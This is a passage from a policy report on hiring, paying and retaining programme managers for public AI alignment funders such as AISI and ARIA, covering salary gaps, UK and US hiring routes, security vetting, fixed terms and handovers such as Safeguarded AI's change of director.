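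Changing the pension rule would reduce this candidate's two-year cost by only about £41,000, or 8%. Paying them the same £230,000 as the chief research officer would reduce it by about £260,000, leaving the shares as the main loss. A government can't grant company shares, so even a generous salary won't fully compensate people with large unvested holdings. The cheapest remedy would be for the company to let the person's shares keep vesting during a posting, but then a public official would be profiting from a company whose interests they might affect.

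The pay gap is much smaller for most of the field. In McAleese's count of technical AI safety staff, over three-quarters worked at universities, non-profits, start-ups and training programmes. A British lecturer typically earns less than AISI's Level 4 salary, so a Level 4 offer could be a large pay rise. A funder that looks first at these people can avoid much of the problem of competing with company pay, provided it doesn't lose them to a company two years later.

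### Ways of narrowing the gap

An allowance is the simplest way to pay more without changing a whole grade. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* tells applicants that the allowance is an unrestricted part of their salary. This probably needs saying because candidates from industry may mistake it for an expense budget. AISI has also placed its technical research posts outside the civil service pay framework for digital and data specialists. Together, these steps nearly double pay at Level 7.

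The drawback of allowances is that people doing similar work can earn very different amounts. An official on a base of £74,605 with no allowance earns about half as much as a Level 7 researcher on the same base. Allowances may also be easier to withdraw than salary, so a careful candidate will ask how long the allowance lasts and who reviews it.

Special rates raise pay for a whole occupation that an agency finds hard to fill. They can help a US funder hire early-career engineers, but they do little for senior researchers because they have the same limit as ordinary grades. The top band in the Department of Commerce's *Special Pay Tables* (2026) stops at $197,200.

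Critical-position pay, a US exception for individual jobs that need exceptional expertise, goes further. An agency can normally pay up to Level II of the Executive Schedule, or Level I in special cases, and needs the president's approval to pay more. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from the US Office of Personnel Management, sets those levels at $228,000 and $253,100. Even a Level I salary would only just reach the bottom of OpenAI's range for its monitoring researcher. Each position also needs a written justification and central approval, and the law allows at most 800 across the government.

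A funder that is exempt from pay scales, as ARIA is, has the most freedom to set salaries. It can decide what a particular person is worth and make an offer within days. But each salary then depends on the judgement of a few managers, who have to defend it to auditors, newspapers and their own staff. The funder can also more easily overpay someone who negotiates well.

#### Resentment among colleagues

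AISI's leadership adverts show how large the pay differences can become. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, from June 2026, describes the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders" of about 200 staff. The director's salary was £100,000 to £162,500, and even the top of that range was £67,500 below the chief research officer's minimum. The difference exists because few civil servants have competing offers from AI companies, but the two still have to run the organisation together. Both adverts have since closed, and de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as AISI's directors that November.

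There is no study of resentment at AISI, but there is good evidence from other workplaces. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas, Moretti and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than the typical colleague in their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those paid more became no happier. Publishing a large pay gap may therefore reduce goodwill among lower-paid staff without increasing it among higher-paid staff.

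In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018) hired Indian manufacturing workers in small teams and randomly varied whether team members earned the same. Unequal pay reduced output and attendance, but not when workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues were more productive. A funder would find this condition difficult to meet, because good judgement about research may take years to show. It can at least publish what each level requires, so that colleagues can see why one post pays more than another, and let existing staff apply for the higher-paid posts.

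#### Political limits

Ministers and legislators care about top salaries for reasons that have little to do with recruitment. A chief research officer on £230,000 has a much higher salary than the prime minister, a comparison British newspapers like to make. For many years, civil-service salaries of £150,000 or more needed a minister's approval, which may help explain why AISI's ordinary scale stops at £145,000.

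In the United States, political restraint limits how fast government pay rises as well as how high it can go. The OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* describes a 1% general rise, with locality pay rates frozen at their 2025 levels. A separate freeze, described in *Updated Guidance Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials*, covers various political appointees paid $197,200 or more. It doesn't apply to General Schedule staff, so a funder has a practical reason not to make its technical jobs political appointments.

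A country that wants only two or three programme managers could easily afford all these measures. Raising three salaries from £145,000 to £230,000 would cost £255,000 a year before pensions and payroll taxes, less than 1% of the £27 million that AISI awarded in the first round of the Alignment Project. If better judgement kept one typical grant from being wasted, the saving would cover most or all of that cost. It is harder to persuade a finance ministry that three pay exceptions won't lead to hundreds more.

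### Whether mission makes up for pay

Public recruiters often argue that the importance of the work compensates for lower pay. Geoffrey Irving's career gives this argument some support. He left Google DeepMind for AISI because he thought technical safety research was progressing too slowly, coordination between AI developers and society lacked resources, and governments had a large role in that coordination. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave for family reasons, he called the job his favourite so far.

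Irving had expected to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He later decided that he had been wrong, partly because he had been seeing the field from inside an AI company. AISI gave him room for independent research as well as direct influence. Soon after he arrived, he was checking the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit. He also thought bureaucratic friction had fallen as AISI's results earned it more freedom.

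Irving's account is good evidence of what attracts a senior researcher, but weak evidence that the same things would attract most of them. He doesn't discuss pay, and he was openly encouraging others to apply for his job. Researchers who looked at the salary and stayed where they were are much less likely to write about their decision. Someone who has spent many years at AI companies can also accept a pay cut more easily than someone who has just bought a home.

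AISI's growth is stronger evidence, because it involves far more people. The institute had a technical team of about 100 by August 2025, less than two years after it opened, and its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. So a government can hire many capable researchers for well under half of what companies pay. But the pay bands suggest that many of these hires were early in their careers, and AISI needed only some of them to have the judgement of a programme manager.

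It is less clear whether AISI could keep growing on these terms. In June 2026, ten months after the earlier figure, it still described its technical staff as "over 100". It may have been struggling to recruit, losing people as fast as it hired them, or at the limit of its budget. In October its job board listed eight posts, four of which were invitations to express interest, including one for research directors. By late November, its careers page listed no open technical roles.

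Hiring doesn't look like the bottleneck for AISI as a whole at the end of 2026, since an employer whose main problem was a lack of applicants would probably advertise more than this. It may well be a bottleneck for the most senior people. AISI has a standing invitation to research directors, which suggests that it will make room for a good one whenever they appear, and it went £85,000 above its ordinary scale for the top research job. Specialists may also be hard to hire in the US. CAISI has advertised for security researchers using a hiring process meant for occupations in which NIST has a "severe shortage of candidates", although agencies have a reason to use that label because it speeds up hiring.

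The mission's appeal also depends on conditions that the employer may not control. AISI promises recruits access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product pressure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Had it lost access permanently, it would have had to recruit testers without one of its best attractions.

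A funder depends less on access to models. It can offer a budget and the freedom to use it, which no AI company is likely to give a researcher who wants to support outside work. This will appeal most to people who think the field is neglecting something important, but it will only work if the freedom is real. A candidate who gives up half a million pounds to choose research projects, then spends the first year getting each one past a committee, has been misled about the main benefit of the job.

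### Whether higher pay attracts less motivated people

Some officials worry that higher pay would attract people who care mainly about money. Economists call this adverse selection, and distinguish it from motivational crowding out, in which higher pay weakens the motives of existing staff. Adverse selection is the main concern in recruitment, and researchers have tested for it in the field.

The best-known experiment is by Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. Applicants took intelligence and personality tests and answered a standard questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

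The higher wage, a third above the lower one, attracted people who had earned more in their previous jobs and scored better on the intelligence test. They were at least as motivated by public service as applicants at the low-wage sites. The higher wage also made people who were offered a job about 15 percentage points more likely to accept it. This was especially useful where recruitment was difficult, such as in distant or violent municipalities.

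Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what people in Ugandan villages were told about the likely earnings in a new health-promoter job. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but put off the most socially motivated, who tended to stay longer and perform better. People seem to have taken higher earnings as a sign that the job did less for the community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and colleagues, 2020) compared recruitment posters for health workers in Zambia that stressed either career prospects or service to the community. The career posters drew some less public-spirited applicants, but the people hired through them were more able, just as public-spirited and better at the work.

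The results in Mexico and Uganda may differ because applicants knew different amounts about the job beforehand. A villager who has never heard of a health promoter has to guess what the job is for, partly from the pay. An alignment researcher can read a funder's agenda and talk to its grant holders, so a high salary is less likely to change their view of the work. The Zambian result also suggests that careful selection can screen out the less motivated applicants a better offer attracts.

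The settings of these three studies were very different from hiring a programme manager for alignment. The Mexican study compared wages that differed by a third, whereas Anthropic's midpoint is more than twice AISI's top ordinary salary. The Mexican study also measured motivation with a questionnaire, and applicants for a public job have some reason to exaggerate theirs. It did not track how well the recruits worked. None of the three studies involved people who could return to an employer with a stake in their decisions.

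The worry is also weaker for candidates from AI companies, because most of them would still be taking a pay cut at £240,000, and anyone who cared mainly about money would have little reason to apply. The salary is more likely to tempt people from universities and non-profits, some of whom would double their income. To gauge their motives, a funder can look at what they chose to work on when it paid badly.

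## Choosing a legal route and hiring quickly

A funder can lose a good candidate while it completes the paperwork, even after agreeing a salary. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring, reports in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) that leading AI specialists normally go from application to starting work in one week. American federal agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a job in recent years, against an official target of 80. British departments commonly take two to four months, and the EU's competitions for permanent officials can take a year or more.

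One week is probably about as fast as AI companies hire. The regulator was explaining why it had made an exception. Many researchers in Britain also owe their employer one to three months' notice, so few of them could start that soon. The date of a firm offer matters more than the start date. A company can make an offer within days of the final interview and ask for an answer within a fortnight. A department that still needs six weeks of approvals can't make a firm offer before that deadline.

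Much of the delay comes from rules meant to keep hiring fair. Section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select outsiders on merit after fair and open competition. In practice, the department fixes its criteria, advertises the job, waits for the closing date, scores every applicant and appoints in order of merit. Someone who becomes available a month after the advert closes has to wait for the next one. The panel also can't waive an advertised requirement, such as management experience, for an outstanding theorist.

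### Class approvals in Britain

Section 12 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* allows exceptions to open competition, and the official notes to the Act give the needs of the civil service as one justification. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. A department can usually make a temporary appointment of up to two years without the Commission's approval if the grade and salary are below "pay band 2", the band for directors. At or above that level, the Commission must approve the appointment in advance.

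The band starts at about £100,000, so this rule applies to AISI's technical staff from Level 5 upwards. They aren't senior officials, but the allowance that makes their pay competitive raises it above that threshold. Without a special arrangement, AISI would have had to find each person, write a business case for them and wait for a decision.

AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024. The business case argued that the team had to be working quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government didn't have the technical skills it needed. The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which work as follows:

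1. The department asks for a set number of appointments in a defined area, before it knows whom it will hire.
2. The Commission sets conditions. AISI's covered the type of role and the method of recruitment, including technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The department hires within those limits without asking about each person.
4. It reports the details of each appointee to the Commission at regular intervals, and the Commission checks that the appointments met the conditions.
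5. Every six months, the Commission publishes the names, job titles and appointment lengths of those at pay band 2 or above, leaving out names that are confidential.

The Commission raised the department's allowance once AISI had improved its assessment and reporting. Its account of the pilot doesn't give the old or new allowance, but the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists some of the hires. It names 33 people whose appointments departments reported between April and October 2025. AISI hired 15 of them, all on 24-month temporary appointments. The other 18 were secondees, so AISI seems to have been the only body on the list using this route to recruit its own temporary staff.

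Most of the 15 were engineers, researchers or technical managers, and one was Benjamin Hilton, AISI's head of alignment. So the route has already filled at least one senior post at a public alignment funder, as well as model-testing jobs.

The Commission has since extended the approach to other organisations. It reported ten class approvals for 2024–25 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One allowed Australians to join Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years, and another covered digital specialists on secondment. The 2025 list also includes academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the competition regulator. Some of these may have come in under "bulk approvals", which cover a group of people the department has already named.

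A funder that wants only one or two programme managers may not need a class approval. The Civil Service Commission considered 461 individual requests in 2024–25 and refused eight. It refused none of the 126 requests for new appointments at pay band 2 or above, although it approved 12 only in part. Requests at this level are also routine, with 176 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to the Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). Departments presumably drop their weakest cases before submitting them, so the refusal rate makes approval look a little easier than it is. A class approval mainly saves time, because the department can make an offer on the day it decides.

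ARIA doesn't need any of this because its staff aren't civil servants. A government could permanently free its alignment funder from these rules by setting it up the same way. But ARIA took nearly two years to go from a bill in parliament to a working agency, which is too slow for a minister who needs a programme manager this spring.

### Patronage, narrow networks and scrutiny

Open competition makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to their friends. In the summer of 2024, newspapers reported that the new Labour government had brought a party donor and several allies into the civil service by exception. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) followed that autumn and covered 550 exceptions that departments had approved themselves in July and August, about half the usual number for two months. The Commission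 was largely satisfied, but it found that a few departments had cited financial reasons, and some had asked for the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. It also found two minor breaches in record-keeping.

The review is only partly reassuring, because it relied on departments' own reports and didn't re-examine individual decisions. It also excluded appointments at pay band 2 and above, including AISI's 15 hires. More seriously, audits in 2024–25 found that some departments had exceeded the salary threshold without getting approval first. By March 2026, just over half of departments had fully adopted the review's recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026).

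In alignment, hiring from a narrow network is probably a bigger danger than political patronage. Many of the field's senior people have worked together, and a manager who has to find a good theorist within a month will think first of former colleagues. The published list wouldn't expose this, because it names the successful candidate but doesn't show how AISI found them or whom else it considered. The risk is greater for a programme manager than for an engineer, because a programme manager hired through a network may then award grants to the same network.

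Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says it helped AISI "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles with judgement and flexibility. She has a good case on technical ability, since AISI puts candidates through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, more than many civil service competitions require. But these tests can only show that the person hired is good, not whether someone better, whom nobody on the team knew, had a chance to apply. The Commission is also defending a scheme it designed, and nobody independent seems to have compared AISI's class-approval hires with people recruited normally.

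AISI advertises many of its technical jobs anyway, which answers much of the objection. A funder could keep a public advert for programme managers open permanently, give every candidate the same work test, including people staff recommend, and record how it found each appointee. The Commission already expects departments to explain how they found an appointee when they justify an exception. These steps would add days rather than months to the process. Alternatively, the funder could hold an ordinary open competition before it has a vacancy and keep a reserve list of those who pass. That would avoid the need for an exception, though the best people on the list may have taken other jobs by the time the funder calls them.

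### The American routes

US agencies have more legal routes for hiring than British departments, and each route has its own conditions. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and LawAI, compares the main routes for bringing outside AI specialists into government during a crisis. It favours appointments lasting days or weeks, whereas a programme manager needs several years.

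The table below adds the special authority in 10 U.S.C. 4092, which lets DARPA and a few other defence bodies hire scientists and engineers outside the usual system. The terms shown for it are those in force in 2025.

| Route | Who may use it | Speed | Pay ceiling | Maximum length | How often agencies use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Agencies with a critical need or severe shortage that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) recognises | Occasionally days to an offer; usually much longer | Usually $197,200 | None; can be permanent | Often for technical jobs, including at CAISI |
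| Excepted service, Schedule A | Any agency, for categories of job that OPM has approved | Weeks or months | Usually $197,200 | From 60 days a year to four years for the categories most relevant to AI | Often overall, for example for lawyers |
| Special science authority, 10 U.S.C. 4092 | DARPA and a few other defence bodies | Set by the agency; no advert needed | Up to $228,000; about $380,000 for five DARPA posts | Four years, plus up to two more | Routinely at DARPA, which may fill up to about 140 posts this way |
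| Experts and consultants | Nearly all agencies | Potentially fast, but internal checks can slow it | About $163,000 a year in 2025; may work unpaid | Usually two years if more than half-time; no limit if occasional | Sparingly |
| Special government employee | Any agency, as a status given to someone it hires by another route | Depends on the other route | Depends on the other route | 130 days in any 365 | About 2,000 people a year outside federal boards, 2005–2014 |

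Direct hire is the simplest way for a civilian funder to make a long appointment. The agency doesn't have to rate and rank every candidate, but it must still advertise the post and give priority to some federal workers who have lost their jobs. According to one expert consulted for the surge-capacity report, direct hire had in rare cases taken several days, excluding security clearance. It doesn't raise the pay limit, so a candidate whom OpenAI also wants to hire will probably turn down even a quick offer.

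Schedule A is a collection of separate hiring permissions. The one for a "critical hiring need" lasts only 30 days, with one 30-day extension. The one for university faculty allows 130 working days a year, enough for a part-time adviser. Another, for fellowships and exchanges with industry, allows up to four years and could suit a programme manager, but the agency would first have to set up a fellowship or exchange programme. OPM can also create new categories without Congress's approval, so Schedule A would be the easiest rule to change if the administration wanted several agencies to hire alignment specialists quickly.

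The special science authority fits the job best. DARPA can choose someone without a competition and appoint them for roughly the length of a research programme. For five posts, it can pay up to 150% of the top rate on the Executive Schedule, which is well within the range that OpenAI advertises for alignment researchers. The National Science Foundation and NIST can't use this authority, but Congress has already given a similar power to a civilian funder, the energy agency ARPA-E, in its founding law.

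The expert and consultant route is poorly suited to hiring a programme manager, because regulations bar these appointees from doing the work of regular employees, supervising staff or making final decisions on substantive policy. But they can advise on proposals, and a funder hiring its first programme manager could use this route to bring alignment researchers into the technical interviews. The route has the same weakness as the British exceptions. When an inspector general examined the Federal Trade Commission's use of unpaid experts, the agency had no documented process for finding and recruiting them.

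Special government employee status eases some conflict-of-interest rules, so it appeals to people who hold company shares. But its limit of 130 days a year is about half a working year, too little time to supervise a portfolio of research grants. A funder might give this status to a senior reviewer who keeps a job elsewhere.

#### Why the fast routes are often slow

LawAI's version of the report estimates that even the routes it recommends usually take three to six months, which is no faster than the 100-day average for all federal jobs. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The estimate was originally for staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which excludes people from for-profit companies, and a guide for agencies suggested that Schedule A takes about as long. Still, an exemption from competition doesn't seem to be enough to get candidates a quick offer.

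Some of the remaining delay comes from the agency. Hiring staff often can't tell one AI specialism from another, and lawyers may have to check the scope of an unfamiliar kind of appointment. AISI's experience in Britain suggests that settling the conditions before there is a candidate would partly help. Without any change in the law, a US funder could have its lawyers approve a standard job description and its managers agree a pay range in advance, leaving only the choice of person.

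### Proposals for new hiring powers

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into a much larger body, with 80 to 150 technical staff, that would fund alignment research as well as test models. It would hire through direct hire and the excepted service, and pay staff on senior scientist scales, with retention bonuses. These powers mostly exist already, and the senior scales stop at $228,000, so the proposal would do more to add posts than to attract the most expensive candidates.

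The surge-capacity report recommends that Congress create a hiring authority for AI security specialists, whom it defines to include alignment researchers. If Congress doesn't, OPM could create a Schedule A category for them. The report also proposes a national reserve of experts whom the government has already vetted and can call up in a crisis. A reserve would be useful after a serious AI incident but wouldn't give a funder anyone to run a three-year programme.

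Both are think-tank proposals, not law. For an alignment funder, extending the special science authority to a few posts at the National Science Foundation and NIST would be a more modest change and would probably do more good. DARPA already uses that authority to hire programme managers. A limit of five or ten posts per agency would make it easier for Congress to watch for favouritism.

### Vetting and nationality

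After a funder makes an offer, security vetting can delay the start by longer than recruitment took. In the United States, a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Someone who already holds a clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that the new employee can do little useful work.

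Past drug use is a particular problem for recruits from the San Francisco area. Agencies often disqualify applicants who used illegal drugs in the year before applying, even if the drug was cannabis and its use was legal under state law. Practice varies between agencies, so candidates may be unable to tell beforehand whether an honest answer will rule them out.

In Britain, having lived abroad may make it hard for a candidate to get security clearance. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires at least ten. A British citizen who has just spent five years at a company in San Francisco could therefore have trouble with even the lowest level, however quickly the institute makes an offer.

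Some AISI roles don't need vetting, and a funder should need it less often than a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Most alignment grants pay for work that researchers intend to publish. A funder can therefore require clearance only for programmes that involve classified material, or let a new programme manager start on open research while the checks continue. Requiring clearance for every post would exclude good candidates for little benefit.

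Nationality requirements can exclude candidates altogether. CAISI's citizenship requirement excludes a large part of the American talent pool, since non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022. One Schedule A permission allows agencies to hire non-citizens when they can't find a qualified citizen, but these hires can't hold a security clearance and can get only limited access to classified material. The EU generally requires its contract staff to be citizens of a member state, so a British researcher at Google DeepMind in London would need an exception to join the AI Office.

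AISI has much more freedom, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. For other roles, applicants must meet the ordinary civil service rules, for example by being a Commonwealth citizen or having permanent residence in the UK. It therefore matters how a programme manager's job is classified. If the personnel department classifies it as grants administration, an American alignment researcher without settled status may be ineligible for a job that AISI could have offered them as a technical post.

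## Fixed terms, turnover and loss of continuity

ARIA appoints its programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). DARPA's programme managers usually stay for three to five years, and directors at the energy agency ARPA-E typically serve three. AISI, which doesn't follow the DARPA model, appoints technical staff for 24 months when it hires them without open competition.

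Candidates can't count on an extension. The advert for ARIA's third cohort, which closed in September 2026, offered a three-year contract and only the "possibility" of more.

There is little data on how long people stay. Eight directors joined in October 2023, according to ARIA's *Programme Directors*. None had left by September 2025, when Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he would have expected to lose at least one. He thought the first departures were at least 18 months away, which would have taken all eight past three years, but David Dalrymple handed over the Safeguarded AI programme within eight months. A mitochondria programme that a second-cohort director was shaping in 2025 also had a different director by October 2026. ARIA does seem to keep people beyond the first three years, however, as its *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*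 shows that at least three of the other seven from 2023 were still running funding calls in November 2026.

### Why funders limit the term

The usual argument for fixed terms is that they create urgency. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA programme manager whom ARIA chose as its chief executive from February 2026, says the time limit at DARPA made her more ambitious and more decisive. A permanent official loses little personally by giving a doubtful project another year, while someone with two years left gives up a chance to fund something better. This is plausible, but it comes from an agency describing its own model to possible recruits, and nobody seems to have compared the decisions of fixed-term and permanent programme managers.

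Fixed terms also bring in people with recent knowledge. Gur told MPs that parts of any programme's thesis would probably be out of date after three to five years. In AI this can happen sooner. Dalrymple published his thesis in early 2024 and had abandoned one of its main assumptions by November 2025. But he noticed the problem himself while still in the job, so his case supports keeping programme managers close to research as much as it supports replacing them.

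A temporary manager may also be less cautious. Officials who expect to spend thirty years in one ministry have good reason to avoid a public failure, whereas someone returning to a university in three years has less of a government career to protect. However, a temporary manager may have more to lose from turning down applicants, because alignment is a small field and someone rejected in year two could be on a hiring committee in year four.

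Finally, it is much easier to ask a researcher for three years than for a whole career. ARIA expects its directors to step away from their usual work and return to their fields afterwards. Its profiles of two first-cohort directors, Gemma Bale and Sarah Bohndiek, describe them as current members of staff at Cambridge, and in its 2026 advert ARIA was open to an 80% working week for exceptional candidates. For a funder trying to attract alignment researchers who don't want to become administrators, this is probably the best reason to limit the term.

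### How long the grants outlast the manager

Grants often outlast the term of the manager who chose them. For example, a funder might appoint a programme manager for 36 months. If the manager spends six months designing a programme and another six running the call, three-year grants would begin in month 12 and end in month 48, a year after the manager's term ends.

The table repeats the calculation for other terms. It assumes that the manager reviews every project quarterly, as ARIA's directors do.

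| Term | Months left when the grants begin | Quarterly reviews the manager carries out, out of 12 | Months from the manager's departure to the end of the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| Three years | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| Five years | 48 | 12 | None, with 12 months to spare |

Two years is too short for a manager starting a programme from nothing. The manager would leave before most projects had produced much, and before finding out whether the choices were good. A two-year term makes more sense for someone taking over a programme that is already running.

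A five-year term covers the whole programme only if the manager runs just one. A manager who began designing a second programme in month 24 would start its grants in month 36, and they would end in month 72, again a year after the manager had left.

The actual gap is likely to be longer because research runs late. With ARPA-E's average overrun, a three-year grant would last about 44 months. If it began one year into a manager's three-year term, it would continue for about 20 months after the manager who chose it had left. Managers also need to find their next job before they leave. Gur told MPs that ARIA's directors work under high pressure, with "uncertainty around what is next".

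Slow recruitment makes this worse. ARIA opened applications for its third cohort in August 2026 for a start in May 2027, according to Fisher's *Become an ARIA Programme Director*. If the funder in the example began recruiting only when the manager left and took the same nine months, the successor would arrive in month 45, with three months left on the grants.

Allison Gardner, one of the MPs questioning Gur, objected to the short horizon. She said that after three years, a researcher doing something new may only just have got the apparatus working, and then has to look for funding again. Gur accepted that this was a real tension and said that a successful programme might lead to a second or third one.

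Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair until September 2026, told MPs that ARIA has failed if nobody else wants to pick up a programme after three to five years. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that he resigned over a new role at Anthropic.

Clifford's test suits medical devices better than alignment. A company may well pay to develop a promising brain implant, but few organisations will pay to continue work that mainly shows a popular safety method fails on stronger models. An alignment funder should therefore start looking for further funding about a year before the manager leaves, or hold back some of its own budget.

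### Safeguarded AI under two directors

Safeguarded AI shows how a handover can work in practice. Dalrymple had spent five years developing the idea before he joined ARIA, so he could design the programme quickly. It was under way by mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, about 14 months after his first three years would have ended. That gap is close to the one in the invented example.

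Nora Ammann joined Dalrymple in 2024 as technical specialist, in effect his deputy. She had co-founded PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, and led it since 2021. Ammann recalls in *New executive team and board* that she hadn't considered leaving until Dalrymple encouraged her to apply. In August 2024, ARIA (2024) announced that Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, was joining as scientific director.

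The first big change came in late 2025, while Dalrymple was still in charge, when ARIA dropped the specialised AI systems in the original plan. ARIA had earmarked £18 million for them, and applications were about to close. Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that he would probably select nobody because general models were improving so fast. Rowstron asked why they didn't stop the selection immediately. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that this hadn't occurred to him, but he agreed quickly, and so did Gur when they called him.

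ARIA next changed the part of the programme meant to show the tools working in practice, where it had funded early projects on physical systems controlled by software. It cancelled a planned second call and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let the existing projects run to their scheduled end.

By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had become the programme's technical adviser and Ammann had succeeded him as director. The researchers building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. In May Ammann published a new thesis for ARIA, which gave two reasons for the change of direction. AI was progressing quickly, and countries now seemed less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. The cybersecurity call opened the same month, and by October ARIA had chosen eight projects, worth £22 million. In early November ARIA's website still named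 Ammann as director for that call.

The handover seems to have gone well so far, although ARIA is almost the only source on it and the new projects have barely started. It is weak evidence that new leaders bring new directions, since Dalrymple began the change and his deputy completed it. It is better evidence for having a deputy, because within about six months of the decision to stop the £18 million selection, Gur had handed over to Fisher and Dalrymple had given up the director's job, but Ammann could still explain the decision.

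The programme's purpose has shifted as well. In 2024 it aimed to build support for keeping powerful AI behind verified safeguards. By late 2026 most of its new money was going towards proving that important software and hardware are secure. ARIA says the core mission is the same, and each step was reasonable given how fast AI was advancing. But a government that had paid mainly for alignment research could fairly ask whether it was still getting that research, and a new director is poorly placed to answer for a predecessor's promises.

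### Keeping what the manager knows

#### Overlapping appointments

ARIA staggers its intakes, with the second cohort arriving 18 months after the first, so newcomers can learn how the agency works from the directors already there. Staggering helps less with technical expertise, because a plant biologist who can explain ARIA's contracts to a new colleague couldn't take over an alignment programme.

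A funder with a single alignment post therefore needs the successor to overlap with the outgoing manager. In the invented example, a successor who started in month 30 would have six months alongside the manager, which would cost about £73,000 at AISI's top ordinary salary. If recruitment took nine months, the advert would have to appear in month 21, when the grants were only nine months old. Few finance departments will find it natural to advertise a job 15 months before the current holder leaves.

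ARIA also accepts applications from pairs who want to run a programme together. Bale and Bohndiek, for example, share one on climate tipping points. Having two directors protects a programme if one falls ill or resigns, but Bale and Bohndiek both joined in October 2023, so their terms could end together. Starting one co-director a year after the other would avoid this.

#### Deputies

A deputy can work on a programme from the start and already know the grant holders when the manager leaves, but promoting the deputy leaves the deputy's post to be filled. After Ammann's promotion, Safeguarded AI had a new science and technology lead, Agustín Martínez Suñé, and in June 2026 ARIA advertised for another technical lead to help run the cybersecurity call.

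A manager tends to recruit a deputy who finds the programme convincing and who may have the same blind spots. This is a drawback for a funder that wants fresh thinking, but the funder can reduce the risk by asking a sceptical outsider to review the programme at the handover, before the new manager has defended it in public.

#### Written theses

Ammann's thesis is a good model of what a manager can write down for a successor. It sets out which expectations proved wrong, where the £18 million went, which calls have closed and when the programme ends. A newcomer could read it and disagree with it, which is hard to do with assumptions a predecessor never wrote down.

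A public document won't include the fact that one team is struggling or that a reviewer's doubts about another now look justified. The outgoing manager should therefore write a private note on each grant, giving the reasons for funding it, its past ratings and the result that would justify stopping it. For the lie-detector project described earlier, the manager might write that funding should end if the detector fails on a model that lies without being told to.

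#### Staged funding

Dividing a grant into stages gives the funder set points at which to stop or continue. In one call for Safeguarded AI's tools, ARIA planned projects of 27 and 30 months, with a "go/no-go" decision after the first 12. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the cybersecurity projects run in eight-week sprints so that teams can keep adjusting their aims. Such short stages suit engineers checking software, but a theorist working on why training produces deceptive models may have nothing to show even after forty weeks.

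The timing of these decisions matters as much as their number. In the example, a decision 12 months into the grants would fall in month 24, when the manager knew the projects well. The next annual decision would fall in month 36, just as the manager was leaving and had little reason to start an argument. Month 33 would be better, because an overlapping successor could take part. But too many stages would bring back Gardner's problem, because a university will struggle to recruit a good postdoctoral researcher for a job that might end within a year.

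### Unplanned departures

A funder can prepare for a departure if it knows the date. In December 2023 Geoffrey Irving agreed to join AISI, and he started in April 2024. In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit. He had served about two years, less than an ARIA director's first term.

Irving's job had also broadened, which made him hard to replace. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on one specialism, structured arguments that an AI system is safe. By the end, he spent about 80% of it on work across most of AISI's research teams and the rest on alignment. A deputy in any one team would have known only part of what he knew. He reduced the loss by staying on as an adviser.

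That August, AISI appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Both had long advised on technology policy, which should help AISI with ministers but doesn't replace Irving's research judgement. Irving called AISI his favourite job and still left, so a longer contract or a higher salary might not have kept him.

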